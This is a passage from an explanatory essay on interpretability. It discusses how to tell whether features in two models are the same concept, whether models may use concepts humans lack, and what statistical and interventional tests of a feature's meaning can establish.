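If two models each have a cat feature, researchers may want to know whether it is the same one. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the same" here. Translation means that one model's features can be used to reconstruct the other model's state for the same input. Concept consistency means that the same input activates the same numbered features in both models. Researchers can require either one to hold for each input, which requires known pairs, or require only that the overall distributions agree, which doesn't.

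To test which kinds of training recover shared concepts, Dhimoila and colleagues created data whose underlying factors they knew. Each of two systems represented an input as 64 numbers, generated from 32 hidden factors, with four active at a time. The systems shared all 32 factors, eight, or none. The researchers then trained an autoencoder for each system to recover its factors. They counted a shared factor as recovered only if the features with the same number in both autoencoders each had a correlation of at least 0.8 with it.

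| What training required | Recovered, all 32 shared | Recovered, 8 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction within each system | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Also matching distributions | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Also the same features for each pair | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Also accurate translation of each pair | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| All of these together | 0.950 | 0.975 |

The scores are averages over five runs. Paired translation recovered nearly everything, while matching distributions recovered almost nothing. Reconstruction alone found the factors within each system but numbered them in an arbitrary order, and two random orders of 32 items agree on 1/32 of them on average, or about 0.03. Pairs alone weren't enough, since requiring the same features without translation scored at most 0.1.

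Distribution matching failed because all the shared factors in the invented data were equally common and equally strong, so exchanging any two of them left the distributions unchanged. The circle of weekdays has the same kind of symmetry, but here there are 32! equally good matchings instead of 14. Real concepts differ in how often they occur and what they occur with, so the invented data are an unusually hard case.

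Dhimoila and colleagues found that matching distributions also failed to recover the correspondence for individual images in real vision models. But vec2vec translated between text models without paired examples by adding other requirements, so the failure is evidence against these training objectives, not against every method that works without pairs.

The condition with no shared factors tests whether paired training creates common concepts. Across the five runs, a statistical test found no shared features after either kind of paired training or the full combination, and the autoencoders still recovered at least 99.7% of each system's private factors. The separation wasn't complete, however, because after the full training, changing one system's private factor still changed some factor in the other slightly more than a shuffled comparison would predict.

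With real vision models, pairing 1% of the images matched or exceeded the scores from pairing all of them. That is still about 12,000 pairs, and each pair is an anchor that the researchers supplied. The framework also assumes that independently trained models recover the same underlying concepts, so a good score within it can't prove that assumption.

Dhimoila and colleagues checked their alignment score against human judgement. People saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in a second model. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times higher for well-aligned features than for features from models trained without alignment. This shows the score tracks something people can see. But the images were again the strongest examples, and two features could share those yet respond differently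 to foxes at dusk.

### Features without a human counterpart

Some researchers think it is a mistake to start with a human category, such as cat, and search the model for a matching feature. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose inventing new words for machine concepts. For example, researchers once found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

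The best evidence Hewitt and colleagues cite comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the players, but they could learn them. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a surprising move that the program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016, and suggest that a general concept lay behind it. This is weaker evidence, because a program could find a surprising move by searching further ahead with familiar concepts.

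Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They begin by counting the possible distinctions. Each distinction divides a model's possible states into two groups, so *N* states allow 2^*N* distinctions. Ten states allow 1,024. With infinitely many states, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions. Real networks have finitely many states, but most of their distinctions would still take impossibly long to describe.

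The argument shows little about actual models. Nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary collections of states that no system would use, and the same reasoning applies to a brain or a bucket of sand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models contain such representations is an empirical question. They propose searching for candidates, which should be easy to find again, have reliable effects when researchers alter them, and have no stable description in human terms despite every attempt to find one.

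The "coff" feature shows how hard the last condition is to check. Under the label "references to coffee", it looked erratic, and someone might have taken it for an alien concept. The better description, text containing "coff", is easy to understand, even though people have no everyday word for that category. A label can fail because the description is poor, because the autoencoder has mixed several features together, or because people lack the concept. Researchers need to rule out the first two explanations before the third becomes credible.

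There are good reasons to expect a model's internal features to overlap heavily with human categories. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and further training shapes their behaviour using human instructions and ratings. Human categories are among the most useful regularities in such data. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but argue that the overlap found so far is partly a result of the methods used to find it. Probes need human labels, and researchers judge even autoencoder features by whether someone can name them.

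Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the optimistic conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They argue that research on the inner workings of models can't succeed unless this is true, which is a reason to hope for it but not evidence. Hewitt and colleagues dispute a related view, that larger models will converge on human concepts, because systems that surpass people are likely to use ideas that people don't yet have. Both sides could be right about different subjects. A model trained on captions is likely to acquire something close to "cat", whereas a program that learned chess by playing itself had no human categories to copy.

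### What a passed test establishes

Suppose a cat feature matches the human category on all of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some collection. If its true error rate on that collection were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so researchers can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. If the model also behaves as expected when they suppress, swap or strengthen the feature, they have reason to think that the model uses it.

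This doesn't extend to inputs that are rare in the collection. If one picture in 100,000 shows a small fox at dusk, there is only about a 3% chance that the 3,000 include one. Researchers have to look for such cases deliberately, as with the funeral sentence for coffee and coffins. Each case can rule out a rival label, but other rivals will always fit everything tested so far.

Even a test on the foxes wouldn't show whether a response to them was a mistake, because that depends on which of the further facts cited by Fodor, Millikan and Shea determine content.

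Intervening on a model's features can sometimes distinguish properties that no input could. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, a feature for one will be active on exactly the same animals as a feature for the other. But forcing the heart feature on might make the model write about heartbeats, while forcing the kidney feature on might make it write about urine. This would be good evidence that the features differ in content, provided we already know what the words in the model's output refer to.
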